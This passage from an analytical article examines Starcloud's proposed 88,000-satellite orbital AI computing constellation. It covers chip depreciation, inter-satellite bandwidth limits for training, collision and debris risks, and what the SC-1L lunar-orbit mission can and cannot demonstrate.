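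Chips also lose value as better ones appear. Turyshev multiplies the cost of useful computing by

x ÷ (1 − e^(−x)), where x = (yearly loss rate + yearly improvement in rival chips) × years in orbit.

With losses of 10% a year, improvement of 20% a year and five years in orbit, x is 1.5 and the cost rises by a factor of 1.93. Chips in a ground data center age as fast, so this comparison is partly unfair to satellites. But a ground data center's owner can put new chips in the same building, while Starcloud would have to discard the solar panels and radiator with the old chips. Older chips can still earn money if computing remains scarce. Starcloud predicts such a shortage, which would help its plan.

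### Links between satellites

Training a large model in orbit looks far less practical than running one. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* compares 8,000 racks on Earth with 8,000 satellites flying in formation. Half of the racks can send the other half 28,800 terabytes of data per second, compared with 10 for satellites arranged in a cube and connected by today's Starlink lasers. The paper roughly estimates that the slower connections would make training more than 100 times as expensive in orbit.

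Google hopes to build laser links about 100 times faster than Starlink's. That would narrow the gap to a factor of about 29, but delays would still be much longer because each message would pass through many satellites. According to the paper, affordable training of the largest models in orbit is unlikely even within ten years.

For inference, one satellite can hold a copy of the model and answer requests by itself. That suits Starcloud, because Johnston wants to offer services that can tolerate delays of 50 milliseconds or more, such as writing code, processing business documents and answering customer service requests. The text involved is small, so even modest links could carry a lot of it, though video would be much harder to carry.

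### Collisions and burning satellites

Around 15,000 active satellites were in low Earth orbit in April 2026, according to Secure World Foundation's *Comments on Starcloud’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026). Starcloud would add 88,000, nearly six times as many. The foundation, which works on the responsible use of space, points out that safety limits written for single satellites work poorly for very large fleets. If each Starcloud satellite had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, the operator should expect 88 collisions. If 99% of the satellites left orbit properly, 880 would not. Replacement satellites would add to both numbers every year.

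Starcloud could do better than those limits, and it has a strong commercial reason to avoid losing satellites. But it has operated only one, so there is little evidence about how it would manage a fleet. The foundation recommends that the FCC approve the constellation in phases, with each expansion depending on how the earlier satellites perform.

Altitude makes this worse, because a dead satellite comes down from 500 km within years but can stay up for more than a century at 850 km. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris-prevention plan only for orbits below 600 km, Canales reports, and Starcloud's proposed range starts at 600 km. Starcloud should probably expect a similar restriction, since it has far less experience than SpaceX in steering large numbers of satellites. It would then have to fly its satellites lower, where they would use more propellant to stay up.

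Satellites that leave orbit properly burn up and release fine aluminum oxide particles into the upper atmosphere. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* cites a simulation in which about 10,000 tonnes a year changed temperatures there by around 1.5 °C. A full Starcloud constellation with a five-year life would return about 53,000 tonnes of satellites a year. Astronomers also object to the light and radio noise from large constellations. According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, so these objections may delay Starcloud less than concerns about debris.

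### Which parts of the plan would SC-1L test?

Turyshev divides orbital computing by customer. Processing data for a nearby spacecraft can be worth a high cost if the link to Earth is slow. General computing for people on Earth has to match the price of computing in data centers there. SC-1L belongs to the first category and nearly all of the constellation's 88,000 satellites belong to the second, so the flight leaves most of the assumptions behind the constellation untested.

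| Assumption behind the constellation | Does SC-1L test it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can run for months without repair | Yes, for one computer | Several years of Starcloud-2 |
| Commercial AI chips tolerate radiation | Partly | Many chips at 600 to 850 km |
| AI models can do useful work in orbit | Yes, for camera images | Paying customers on Starcloud-2 |
| Launch falls below $500 per kg | No | Prices that Starship customers pay |
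| Satellites weigh 15 kg per kilowatt | No | A full-size satellite |
| Large radiators are light and cheap | No | Starcloud-2 |
| Lasers can connect satellites and users | No | Starcloud-2 |
| Starcloud can replace 17,600 satellites a year | No | A working factory |
| A large fleet can avoid collisions | No | Years of operating smaller fleets |

SC-1L is a demanding test of remote operation. Because Elytra's link is so slow, Starcloud's engineers will need software that recovers from most faults by itself. They could reuse it on later satellites near Earth, where faster links would make the job easier. But the mission would show only that Starcloud can look after one computer. Running 88,000 satellites would require software to identify which failures need attention, because even one fault per satellite per year would mean about 240 a day.

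A chip's survival in lunar orbit would provide little reassurance about radiation wear near Earth, though it would provide some about heavy nuclei. In quiet conditions, a chip in lunar orbit receives only about a tenth of the dose it would in Google's planned orbit, which at 650 km is within Starcloud's range of altitudes. Starcloud can learn more from particle beams, which let it test many chips and increase the dose. Johnston says the company has completed three rounds of proton tests in Knoxville and one of heavy-ion tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but he gave no results.

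The mission could help most with useful inference. Johnston says customers will pay 100 to 1,000 times as much per GPU-hour for processing in space as for ordinary computing. Suppose a GPU on Earth rents for $2 an hour, and 1 kilowatt in orbit runs two of them. At ordinary prices, the two GPUs would earn $4 an hour and take 7,500 hours to cover a $30,000 launch. At 100 times the price, they would take 75 hours, so launch cost, the main obstacle to the constellation, would hardly matter to this business.

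A good result from SC-1L might therefore help Starcloud win contracts from satellite operators and defense agencies, and that income could pay for larger satellites. Johnston already expects Starcloud-2 to pay for itself this way, but he acknowledges that the market is much smaller than the one for general computing. Prices are high because few companies offer the service, so they would probably fall long before Starcloud had 88,000 satellites to fill. SC-1L also has no announced customer outside Firefly, so even a technically perfect flight may show nothing about what others would pay.

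The flight is better evidence for the lunar data center that Firefly describes as its purpose, which would be a separate business with higher costs. Going from low Earth orbit to lunar orbit takes a speed change of about 4 km per second, so each kilogram delivered there requires roughly three to four kilograms in low Earth orbit, most of it propellant. If launch to low Earth orbit cost $200 per kg, delivery to lunar orbit would cost $600 to $800 per kg, excluding the spacecraft that makes the trip. A lunar data center could never compete for customers on Earth, but it wouldn't need to if rovers, bases and satellites around the Moon had no good alternative.

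SC-1L's results will also arrive late for the larger plan. Starcloud hopes to launch its first satellites on Starship in 2029 or 2030. If the payload starts work in February 2029, the company will have to settle much of the design for those satellites before it has six months of data. Starcloud could still use the results to improve its software, and later batches of satellites could use different chips.
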